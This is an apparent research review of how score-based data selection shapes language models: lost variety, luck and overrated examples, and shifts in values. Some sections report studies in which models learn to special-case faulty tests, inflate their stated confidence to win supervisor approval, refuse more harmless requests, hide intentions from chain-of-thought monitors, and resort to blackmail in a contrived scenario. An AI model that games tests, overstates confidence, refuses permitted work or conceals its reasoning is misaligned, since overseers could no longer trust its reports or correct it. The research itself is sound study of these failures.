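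*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that tuning doesn't make stylistic narrowing worse. The study counted 24 features, such as headers and the phrase "delve into", in the output of four base models and their tuned versions, and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. But in three of the four pairs, the tuned model overused the features more than the base model did, and the average increase was 373%. With so few pairs and such variable data, the tests could easily have missed a large effect, so they are weak evidence that tuning has none.

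### Learning from one's own successes

Self-distillation, a newer method, shows more directly how the objective can narrow a model. A single model acts as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which has been shown a correct answer, scores the attempt token by token. In a common version, that answer is one of the student's own successes, so the model learns from a selected part of its own behavior.

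*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) explains why self-distillation favors common solutions. Ideally, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward treats all correct answers alike, so an answer three times as common as another stays three times as common. In self-distillation, the teacher gives higher scores to attempts that resemble the example it was given, which is usually a common one. If that example doubles the teacher's probability for the common answer and leaves the rare one's unchanged, then without a KL penalty the ratio between them rises from 3 to 6, and the common answer becomes even more likely to be the next example.

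They compared this method with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, on multiple-choice questions from four areas of science. The table shows average accuracy on a single try (pass@1) and the percentage of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 tries (pass@16). The self-distillation figures are for a version with three teachers, each shown a different correct answer.

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
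|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Self-distillation | 68.7 | 75.3 |

In this test, self-distillation did better than reinforcement learning on the first try but worse over 16 tries. Its models still had higher token entropy, which is further evidence against using entropy to measure variety.

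Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of varied problem solving, though. A model that guessed at random among four options would get 25% of questions right on the first try and 99% right at least once in 16 tries. Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning in the last column may therefore be luck.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers asked a small model to find paths through a network in which each route passed through a different category of things, such as birds or fruits, so they could count the kinds of route it used. Self-distilled models used the fewest kinds. They also failed almost completely on harder networks, which only models that had learned a range of routes could solve.

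The teacher was then shown correct answers from other models, in sets ranging from narrow to varied, but the students' answers were narrow every time. In this task at least, varied examples were not enough to prevent this, because the method itself favored whatever was already common.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of research on self-distillation for math, describes this kind of narrowing as the field's dominant failure. It recommends reporting pass@k as well as average accuracy, since the average can rise while the range of solutions shrinks.

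### How similar different models have become

Narrowing matters more if every model narrows toward the same answers, because switching models then doesn't give more variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended questions taken from real conversations. They sampled 50 answers per question from each model and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

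In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as forming two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this request with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, so the answers do concentrate on one image. But the weaver appeared in only 13.6%, and many less common images made up the rest, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

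Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions as the baseline, and these had a similarity of only about 0.1. Two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format, so they score much higher even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller. Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper to say that the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

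Neither study collected answers from people, so neither shows whether models are more alike than people would be. Sonia Murthy and colleagues did compare models with people in 2025. They found that no model they tested matched the variety in people's concepts, and that preference-tuned models generally showed less variety than models fine-tuned only on instructions. The Hivemind measurements are also weak evidence about selection in particular, because models can resemble one another for other reasons, such as learning from the same web pages or from each other's output.

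### When sameness is what people want

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that whether variety in a model's responses is good depends entirely on the task. When a user asks a factual question, such as the capital of France, variety usually means errors, and when a model has to follow safety rules, variety means it sometimes breaks them. People want variety in brainstorming, and a lack of it in descriptions of social groups can lead to stereotyping. One request can call for both consistency and variety. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same safe dosages every time but a wide range of treatments.

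Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the lost variety came from removing mistakes by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of the loss was beneficial. On math, 57% to 64% remained, and on prompts with strict formatting instructions, 83% did. In creative writing, a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 stories from a tuned model had only as much variety as about 2.6 completely different stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

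Someone who asks for a single story is therefore better off with the tuned model. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern's website, argues that the sameness of tuned models' answers persists because everyone notices that the typical answer improves, while the sameness shows only when someone reads many answers together.

A single answer can also contain several viewpoints. A model that always gives the same balanced account of leaving, staying and trying part-time has no variety across answers, but each reader sees all three options. This is a good defense of repeating one answer when the question is open. It is weak when the question has a clear answer, as when text-davinci-002 gave a balanced response to whether bugs exist.

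Varied answers are useful even when a question has only one right answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, which works only if the model doesn't make the same mistake every time. With 16 samples, this method raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school math by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, although Think also had less room to improve. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, this method made every model less accurate, because the misconception was often the most frequent answer.

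### Getting the variety back

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* also asks the model to give each answer's probability, on the theory that this draws out the range it learned in pretraining. The table shows how varied the ideas were, averaged across models. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
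| Five answers at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. The probabilities also help, and may matter more for stories than the table suggests. Human judges, rating variety from 1 to 4, saw almost no difference between single stories (2.74) and listed ones (2.76), but gave stories listed with probabilities 3.06. For jokes, the ratings were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, in the same order.

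*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that asking a model for answers with probabilities works about as well as asking it for all possible answers, or slightly worse. In one comparison with up to 100 answers per question, also asking for probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage of the possible answers from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increases variety, and janus had seen a similar effect with the Python prompt. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or sampling methods can't fix the loss of variety alone, but they tested turning off Think's reasoning, which didn't restore variety, rather than asking for several answers. Changing how the model picks tokens seems to help less than prompting. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61%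 of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Prompting relies on users knowing to ask, so developers may also want to preserve variety during training. One option is to select within categories, such as by keeping the best bakery answer for each kind of advice. Those answers score 10, 8 and 7, an average of 8.3 instead of the 9 that the top three would give, but all three kinds of advice are kept. Someone has to decide which categories matter, and even then this may not be enough. *PRISM* (2026) points out in its survey of earlier work that adding more solutions to the data doesn't help if training then reduces them to one dominant solution.

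Developers can also change the training reward to encourage variety. In the path-finding task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave a model extra reward for routes that differed from its other attempts. The model used clearly more kinds of route than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and did better on the harder networks. The extra reward was easy to set up because they could check automatically whether two routes differed, which is much harder to do for ideas in essays.

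*Diverse Preference Learning* proposes Soft Preference Learning, a method that separates the two terms of the KL penalty. One term rewards spreading probability over many answers, and the other keeps the model close to the original. Developers can then increase the spread without also tying the model more tightly to the original. Models trained this way produced more varied text and were more accurate on hard problems when allowed many tries.

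Rewarding a model too heavily for varied output can make it much worse at predicting real text. Mahapatra trained small models from scratch with a bonus for less predictable output. The strongest bonus raised the proportion of distinct four-word sequences from 0.28 to 0.80, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 48 to 787.

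## Whether a high score marks good conduct, luck or gaming

A person or a model can get a high score by acting well, by being lucky or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and a model trained on the top scorers learns to do whatever they did. Losing some variety may be worth it if the answers that remain are the best ones, but a high score doesn't guarantee that they are.

Luck matters most when the score measures a result. A rater who reads ten answers about whether to open a bakery judges the advice itself. A developer could instead rank people who had faced that choice by how much money they had five years later. Many at the top would have risked all their savings and happened to succeed, while others who took the same risk would be near the bottom.

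### Imitating the winners of a bad bet

Suppose half the people in a pool take a sure payment of 5. The other half take a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, an average of 3. The pool averages 4.

The winning gamblers make up 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the pool and have the highest payoffs, so a developer who keeps the top 15% keeps only them. A model trained on these examples always gambles and earns 3 on average, less than the 4 it would earn by imitating everyone. The cap of 1/q on how much more common an action can become doesn't prevent this, because gambling only has to double to go from half the pool to all of it.

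Weighting the examples can avoid this problem or cause a milder version of it. An action's new share is its old share times the average weight of its outcomes, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. If the weights are proportional to reward, the gamble's average weight is 3 and the sure payment's is 5, so the gamble's share falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Exponential weights with a temperature of 2, meaning exp(r/2) for a reward of r, instead raise the gamble's share to about 0.79, because its average weight is 0.3 × exp(5) + 0.7, or about 45.2, while the sure payment's is exp(2.5), or about 12.2.

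| Training data | Average payoff in the data | Share who gamble | Average payoff of an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 4.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
| Top 65% | 6.15 | 23% | 4.54 |
| Weighted by reward | 6.88 | 37.5% | 4.25 |
| Exponential weights | 8.82 | 79% | 3.42 |
| Best of 10 | 9.02 | 80% | 3.39 |
| Top 15% | 10.00 | 100% | 3.00 |

Among the methods that select examples, those with higher-scoring training data produce worse imitators. The developer sees examples with an average score of 10, but most of that score comes from luck, which a model can't imitate.

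The mild cut that keeps the top 65% does best in this table because it removes only the gamblers who lost. But it isn't safe in general. If the gamble paid 20 instead of 10, it would be the better option, worth 6 on average, yet the same cut would still reduce its share to 23%. The imitator would then earn 5.23, less than the 5.50 average for the whole pool.

### How selection sets an attitude to risk

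The weights act like a utility function, the curve economists use to describe how much someone values each possible payoff. Weights proportional to reward are risk-neutral. Weights that rise ever more steeply favor gambles over sure payments with the same average, while weights that level off favor the sure payments. For instance, with weights proportional to the square root of the reward, the gamble's share falls to 30%. Exponential weights favor the gamble at any temperature below about 5.9, even though it is worth less than the sure payment.

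A developer who selects by results therefore also determines how much risk the model takes, perhaps without meaning to. A strict cutoff teaches the model to take whichever action has the best chance of an exceptional result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that when outcomes are random, methods that ask a model to act as it would in a high-reward run favor actions with very high best-case results over actions with a high average.

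Russo's guarantee that imitating successes never lowers the success rate still holds here. If "success" means earning 10, always gambling raises the success rate from 15% to 30%, even though the average payoff falls from 4 to 3.

Language models can learn an attitude to risk from fine-tuning. Buchanan and Foster trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward a chosen level of risk aversion and tested it on investment choices it hadn't seen. With a target of 0.0045, the model's choices implied a value of 0.00456. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also reports that training on multiple-choice questions about financial and operational risks can change a model's risk preferences. Both experiments trained models directly on choices about risk. They make it plausible that training on only the most profitable human decisions would have a similar effect, but they don't test it.

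### Asking for a high reward in a game of chance

Some imitation methods keep every example and label it with its result. Decision Transformer (2021) learns to predict the next action in a recorded run from the current situation and the total reward that followed. To get good behavior, the user asks for the action that goes with a high reward. This effectively selects the best runs after training instead of before it, so luck causes the same problem.

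Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this with a choice among three options, each equally common in the data. One option always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the sure option and one third took this gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

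2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17.

More data can't fix this, because the model has already learned the right proportions. The runs labeled 1 include every gamble that scored 1 and none that failed.

Paster and colleagues proved that a model trained this way can reliably reach a target only if the target is independent of chance events in the environment. A run's total reward usually isn't. The average reward for a way of playing is, so they replaced one with the other in a method called ESPER, which has three steps:

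1. A neural network sorts the runs into groups by how the agent behaved. A second network tries to use the group labels to predict chance events, and the first learns to make the labels useless for that purpose.
2. Each run gets a new label, the average reward of its group.
3. An ordinary imitation model learns to predict actions from the situation and the new label.

In the example of the sure 5, every gambler, including the winners, would get the label 3. A model asked for the behavior labeled 5 would always take the sure payment.

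On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1.0 on the three-option task, and ordinary conditioning on reward scored −0.02. In a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, ESPER scored 0.81 and the ordinary method scored 0.57. Giving the ordinary method 20 times as much 2048 data didn't improve its score. A strong method that estimates the value of each action, instead of imitating good runs, scored 1.0 on the three-option task and 0.70 on 2048.

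These results come from small games, with three training runs per method. Paster and colleagues also acknowledge that ESPER's two competing networks can be sensitive to their settings, and that the method needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves. Few developers could build such a model for a decision like leaving a job.

A weak opponent can make a run look good too. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes a later remedy that labels each run with the reward it would have earned against the strongest possible opponent. The label is accurate only when the environment is deterministic, so the method corrects for weak opponents but not for luck.

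Programs that try to infer what people want from what they do can make a related mistake. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for it with a task called RiskyPath. A safe route reaches a goal worth 1 point in two steps, while a shortcut has an even chance of reaching the goal at once or losing 100 points. Some algorithms treat every outcome, including the lucky one, as something the person could have chosen, so they may wrongly infer that the person's goals favor the shortcut.

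### Language models that run a business

Chance can also affect a language model's results when it works as an agent, for example by buying stock or negotiating. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had language models run the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. In an early attempt at training, they had a 27-billion-parameter model imitate 44 high-profit runs. It did not beat the reference run in any of 24 cases.

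This isn't good evidence for the gambling example, despite the resemblance. Most of the failures were formatting errors and runs that stopped early, so the model never got far enough for luck to matter much.

Bansal and colleagues got better results by having the model continue from mornings saved in earlier runs instead of copying those runs. With the same instructions, the trained model lost more than $10,000 in 8% of its quarters, compared with 25% before training. Its average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could easily be chance.

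To test properly for luck, researchers would train one agent on the most profitable runs and another on runs that used the strategy with the highest average profit. If selecting by results teaches gambling, the first agent's profits should be lower on average and vary more than the second's.

### Why the top scorers are overrated

Scores contain errors even when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 10% of answers by score then have an average score of 2.48, but half of that is error, and their average quality is only 1.24. An answer is more likely to reach the top if the rater overrated it, so the best-rated answers are overrated on average even though no rater is biased.

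With errors of this kind, a stricter cut still improves quality, but only half as much as it raises the score. Quality starts to fall only when errors are especially large among the highest-scoring answers, for example because the scorer badly overrates a few of them.

Suppose one answer in a thousand uses a trick that earns it a score of 5, higher than almost any honest answer gets, though its true quality is −2. The scorer gives every other answer a score equal to its true quality, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the results of best-of-n.

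| n | Chance of picking a trick | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |

At n = 1,000, the score is the best in the table, but the answers are no better than random ones. A scorer that is right 99.9% of the time is good enough for mild selection but not for very strict selection.

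### How far best-of-n can go

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this decline in 2022. People are too expensive to rate the number of answers such a study needs, so the researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, selected answers with the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. True reward under best-of-n followed a simple curve,

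gain = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL divergence, so quality can decline slowly as n increases. If true quality peaked at n = 50, the gain would fall to zero at roughly n = 340,000 under the formula. With a decent reward model, a developer who picks the best of 10 to 30 answers may never reach the point where quality declines. But the effects of repeated selection add up quickly, and with a poor reward model the peak comes much sooner.

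Later theory helps explain why strict selection is so sensitive to mistakes. Aminian and colleagues measure a reward model's error with a weighted average that depends on how strictly it selects. At the mildest setting, this is the ordinary mean squared error, and as selection gets stricter, it approaches the square of the largest error. A reward model can be accurate on nearly every answer and still be unsafe to select with if it badly overrates one. They also cite a 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues that best-of-n has this problem when n is large and the reward model's error stays the same.

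Selection can favor exaggeration even when the scoring works as designed. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, consider an AI agent that states how likely it is to succeed and may act only if a supervisor approves. The agent's score rewards accurate statements, but also rewards tasks it gets approval to do. Suppose the penalty for inaccuracy is the squared error and the chance of approval equals the stated confidence. For a task with a reward of 1, the highest-scoring statement then exceeds the truth by

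w_A / (2 · w_C),

where w_A is the weight on acting with approval and w_C is the weight on accuracy. With weights of 0.2 and 1, an agent with a 70% chance of success scores best by claiming 80%.

If an agent states various levels of confidence at random, best-of-n keeps the inflated ones because they score higher, and a model trained on them learns to overstate its confidence. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Lovén and colleagues ran a best-of-n experiment with 540 configurations and replicated it on two other families of models. The experiment supported all five of their hypotheses.

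### Gaming learned from clean examples

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, showed that finding and removing the answers that game the score may not be enough to prevent gaming.

They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test. The only way to pass every test was to game it, by adding a special case that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The experiment had four steps:

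1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases. It gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem and selected ones that didn't game the tests, using another model as the judge. They also checked answers by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests at any cost and fine-tuned the model on the clean examples.
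4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The fine-tuned model gamed the tests significantly more often than the original model. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, gaming fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. So filtering for clean answers increased gaming only when the researchers also removed the instruction.

Their explanation is that the answers were clean but the reasoning before them often wasn't. The model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered returning a wrong value to satisfy a faulty test, then wrote the correct program anyway. Because the instruction had been deleted, the examples taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked, and it could then act on those thoughts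 when given new problems.

The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data to check whether the examples might instead carry a hidden signal that affects only the model that wrote them. Gaming rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed the tests often to begin with. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more gaming than leaving it in. A hidden signal can't fully explain this difference, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

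The experiment used only 146 examples of one kind of coding task, plus a multiple-choice version. ariana_azarbal and colleagues say the effect it found is almost certainly not why leading models game their tests today. They also report that training on clean examples without the instruction produced nearly as much gaming as training on gamed examples with it. A commenter objected that this comparison is misleading, because keeping the instruction teaches a model to game tests only when told to. When both kinds of examples were used without the instruction, the gamed ones produced the most gaming. Several commenters asked for a version that trained only on the code, without the reasoning, and ariana_azarbal agreed that it would be valuable.

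Another commenter pointed out that developers also leave out the instruction on purpose in practice. They generate answers with a special prompt, then train the model on those answers without the prompt, so that it behaves as the prompt asked by default. The model could also learn any bad habits the prompt encourages, even if every final answer passes inspection.

Flawed scores are still a far more direct cause of gaming. In *Steering RL Training*, which used reinforcement learning instead of selection, models trained with a loophole in the scoring gamed it about 79% of the time, compared with close to zero for models trained without it. How far gaming spreads to new exploits also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some ways of gaming coding problems and testing them on others. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models picked up a general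 tendency to game much more readily than Qwen 3 models, which improved at unfamiliar exploits only when explicitly asked to use them.

### Judging how the result came about

One reply is that developers should score the process as well as the result. A careful rater would mark the gamblers down whether or not they won and notice a program written to satisfy a faulty test.

Math problems are useful for testing this because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) sampled solutions from a 7-billion-parameter math model and had Claude judge them. About 26% of the solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning. A second model then scored the steps in these solutions. Discarding the lower-scoring half removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would remove. The flawed share of the remaining solutions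 fell only from 26% to about 18%.

Even imperfect checks may help over several rounds. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model for five rounds on its own solutions to grade-school problems and tested it on a harder set of 500 problems, where it started at 45.5%.

| Solutions kept for training | After two rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
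| All | 46.0% | 41.4% |
| Right answer | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 48.6% | 51.2% |

Checking only the answers prevented most of the decline but produced almost no lasting gain. The five-point advantage from checking the steps is only 25 problems, so the comparison needs repeating on larger tests.

Judging the process can also mean keeping examples that failed. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 recorded solutions with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer, and found that a model could still learn useful reasoning from the wrong ones. Most of the excluded solutions were long attempts at hard problems, and the model trained without them largely failed to adjust its effort to a problem's difficulty. The full set was also more than twice as large, which may explain some of the benefit.

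Judging the process is harder when the only record of it is a model's own written reasoning. In a reply to a comment on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal noted that the results seem to favor training against a monitor that looks for suspicious intentions, but called this "the forbidden technique". The worry is that a model would keep its intentions and only learn to stop writing them down.

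### Averaging outcomes and cutting less

Averaging repeated plays reduces the effect of luck more directly. If each person in the first example plays ten times and the developer ranks them by average payoff, only about 5% of gamblers beat the sure payment. If ties are broken at random, gamblers then make up about 24% of the top 15%, rather than all of it. An imitator would earn about 4.5, compared with 3 when the developer ranks people by a single play.

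A developer can reduce the effect of luck by averaging results over many people who made similar choices, as ESPER does. Another option is to estimate how good each action usually is and imitate those with above-average estimates. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, tested this on simulated control tasks. Using a sampling method that favored promising actions, they trained agents successfully on data in which poor examples outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. But many of the estimates were so close to the cutoff that which actions were kept depended on random error. Averaging also does little about gaming, since a trick that earns an undeserved high score once will probably earn one every time.

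Filtering less strictly reduces the influence of lucky and overrated examples, and it may hurt performance very little. *OpenThoughts* (2025) generated 63,200 answers to train a reasoning model and tried several ways of filtering them down to 31,600. On math, keeping a random half worked better than any of the filters. Across math, code and science, no filter clearly beat training on all the answers, so the team didn't filter them. The comparison is a little unfair to the filters because training on everything used twice as much data. The result also probably depends on starting with few bad answers. The team got its largest gains from choosing better sources of questions and a better model to answer them.

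## Whether selection changes values or only manner

Even when the scores reward neither luck nor gaming, a model trained on the best answers may learn only what good answers look like, as *LIMA*'s claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches style suggests. Or it may also learn what the writers of those answers favor, refuse and are willing to risk. These two outcomes can look the same in an ordinary chat. Tests that record only which option a model picks should distinguish them, especially if the questions cover new subjects and the model has had further training before the test.

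### The same model trained on different tenths

Zeng and colleagues ran the cleanest test of selection itself, comparing models trained on different tenths of one pool. They used the same starting model, settings and number of training tokens for every run, and repeated each run with three random seeds. During training, the selector scored examples from the pool and kept a tenth of its tokens.

| Tenth used for training | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Tokens per answer | Sycophancy errors |
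|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7 |
| Highest quality score | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8 |
| Hardest for the model to predict | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5 |
| Most varied | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4 |
| High quality, traits matched to the pool | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2 |

Quality selection made the model refuse more often without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal rate rose by 3.9 points for harmful requests and 4.8 points for harmless ones, so the gap between the two rates shrank slightly, from 71.6 to 70.7 points.

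Much of this looks like imitation. Refusals of harmless requests rose by a factor of 1.5, about as much as refusal phrases did in the selected data. The match is also fairly close for the hardest examples, where the phrases were 1.25 times as common as in the pool and refusals of harmless requests rose by a factor of 1.18. But those examples also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, despite the extra refusal phrases, so counting phrases in the data doesn't predict which requests a model will refuse.

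Other behavior barely changed. Under quality selection, sycophancy errors rose by 2.1 points and the score on a truthfulness test rose by 0.7. Zeng and colleagues report the spread between seeds only for the task scores, so changes this small could be noise. They also combine all their measures into a single drift score, but the raw figures are more useful. By their formula, the 0.36 they report for quality selection would mean that behavior moved by about a third of the normal variation between seeds, which would be weak evidence of any change.

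Longer answers are a change in manner. Refusing more harmless requests is closer to a change in values, since it puts caution ahead of helpfulness, but nobody tested whether the change lasted or appeared outside refusal tests. The model had also been through instruction tuning before the experiment, so earlier training had already shaped its behavior.

### Matching the selected examples to the pool

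Zeng and colleagues propose the remedy in the last row of the table. Their method builds the training set one example at a time, each time adding the example with the highest quality score after a penalty. The penalty is larger when the example's traits are already more over-represented in the set. If long answers make up a larger share of the training set than of the pool, the next long answer needs a higher quality score to be selected.

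The remedy barely lowered the task score, from 71.6 to 71.4, and kept answer length and both refusal rates close to those of the random tenth. Keeping 1%, 5% or 25% of the pool instead also gave task scores within 0.2 points of plain quality selection. Balancing topics alone had little effect. It lowered the measure of change in length from 12.3 to 10.8, while balancing style lowered it to 4.4 and balancing everything together lowered it to 3.1. Developers probably can't rely on a constant mix of topics to prevent the other changes.

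Matching protects only the traits that someone has labeled. These labels covered length and layout, refusals, expressions of uncertainty, the handling of users' premises, and subject, but not political stance or attitude to risk. Matching also preserves any leaning the pool already has.

A harder problem is that a trait can survive even after every visible example of it is removed. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments in which the team fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. The fine-tuned model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026 when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the team used the answers that came with Olmo's data.

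The team then picked out the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on those prompts removed the confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same thing happened with 540 role-play prompts and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived scenario. In both cases, the model seemed to pick up related behavior from the remaining answers. The team doesn't know whether milder versions of the trait caused this or the model inferred a whole character from the remaining data.

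Selection can only drop examples. The covariance rule gives the exact change in a trait's average in the training data, but a model may learn more from the data than a label records. Attribute matching may therefore not be a complete solution, though it still improves on selecting by quality alone and takes little effort. The experiment also used a single model as the writer, which makes a consistent character easy to infer. Results might differ for a pool written by thousands of people.

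### When a model acquires its stances

*Value Drifts* measured stances directly. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models on two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and tested the models repeatedly during training. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca of tasks and answers that another OpenAI model wrote. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions.

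Training on WildChat and Alpaca produced different values. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised neutral answers by 1 point and supportive ones by 15. The training examples had the same leanings. Among those related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

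A "neutral" response, however, can be either a refusal or a balanced answer. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals or something like them, while 38% gave a balanced answer. A model that turns neutral on immigration after this training may therefore have learned to decline to answer rather than to hold a moderate view. The stance test can't distinguish between these, so a shift to neutral doesn't show whether the model's values changed or only its manner.

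Preference optimization usually moved stances less. The table shows the percentage-point change in supportive answers after training on UltraFeedback, a standard collection of comparisons. PPO uses reinforcement learning with a reward model, while DPO and SimPO learn directly from the comparisons.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
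| Climate change action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, but that fits some cells better than others. A 27-point rise, for example, is about 70% as large as WildChat's effect on answers about immigration. Nearly all of that rise came from a drop in neutral answers. Opposing answers fell by only 3 points, so the model may simply have become more likely to take a position.

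They attribute the generally small changes to the data. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar stances and differed in length, tone and style. To test this, they had a large model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side.

With this clear contrast, DPO changed stances substantially. On immigration, it raised supportive answers by 53 points when support was preferred and opposing answers by 46 points when opposition was preferred. On abortion, the corresponding increases were 84 and 90 points. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only partway when the preferred stance conflicts with what it learned in fine-tuning, but the abortion result is an exception. In the same Llama model, PPO, which penalizes moving far from the starting model, changed no stance by more than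 14 points. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

The stances a model learns in fine-tuning can therefore still change, but ordinary ratings do little to change them. If preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same stances, keeping only the preferred ones should barely change the balance of stances in the data. Training on the top-rated part of UltraFeedback would then teach mostly manner. But Bhatia and colleagues compared whole datasets and did not train a model on only the top-rated part of one.

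Larger models seem to follow the same pattern. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, versions trained only with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests covered alignment dilemmas, refusals and cheating on a coding task. The team limits its claim to Gemini and says later versions may differ.

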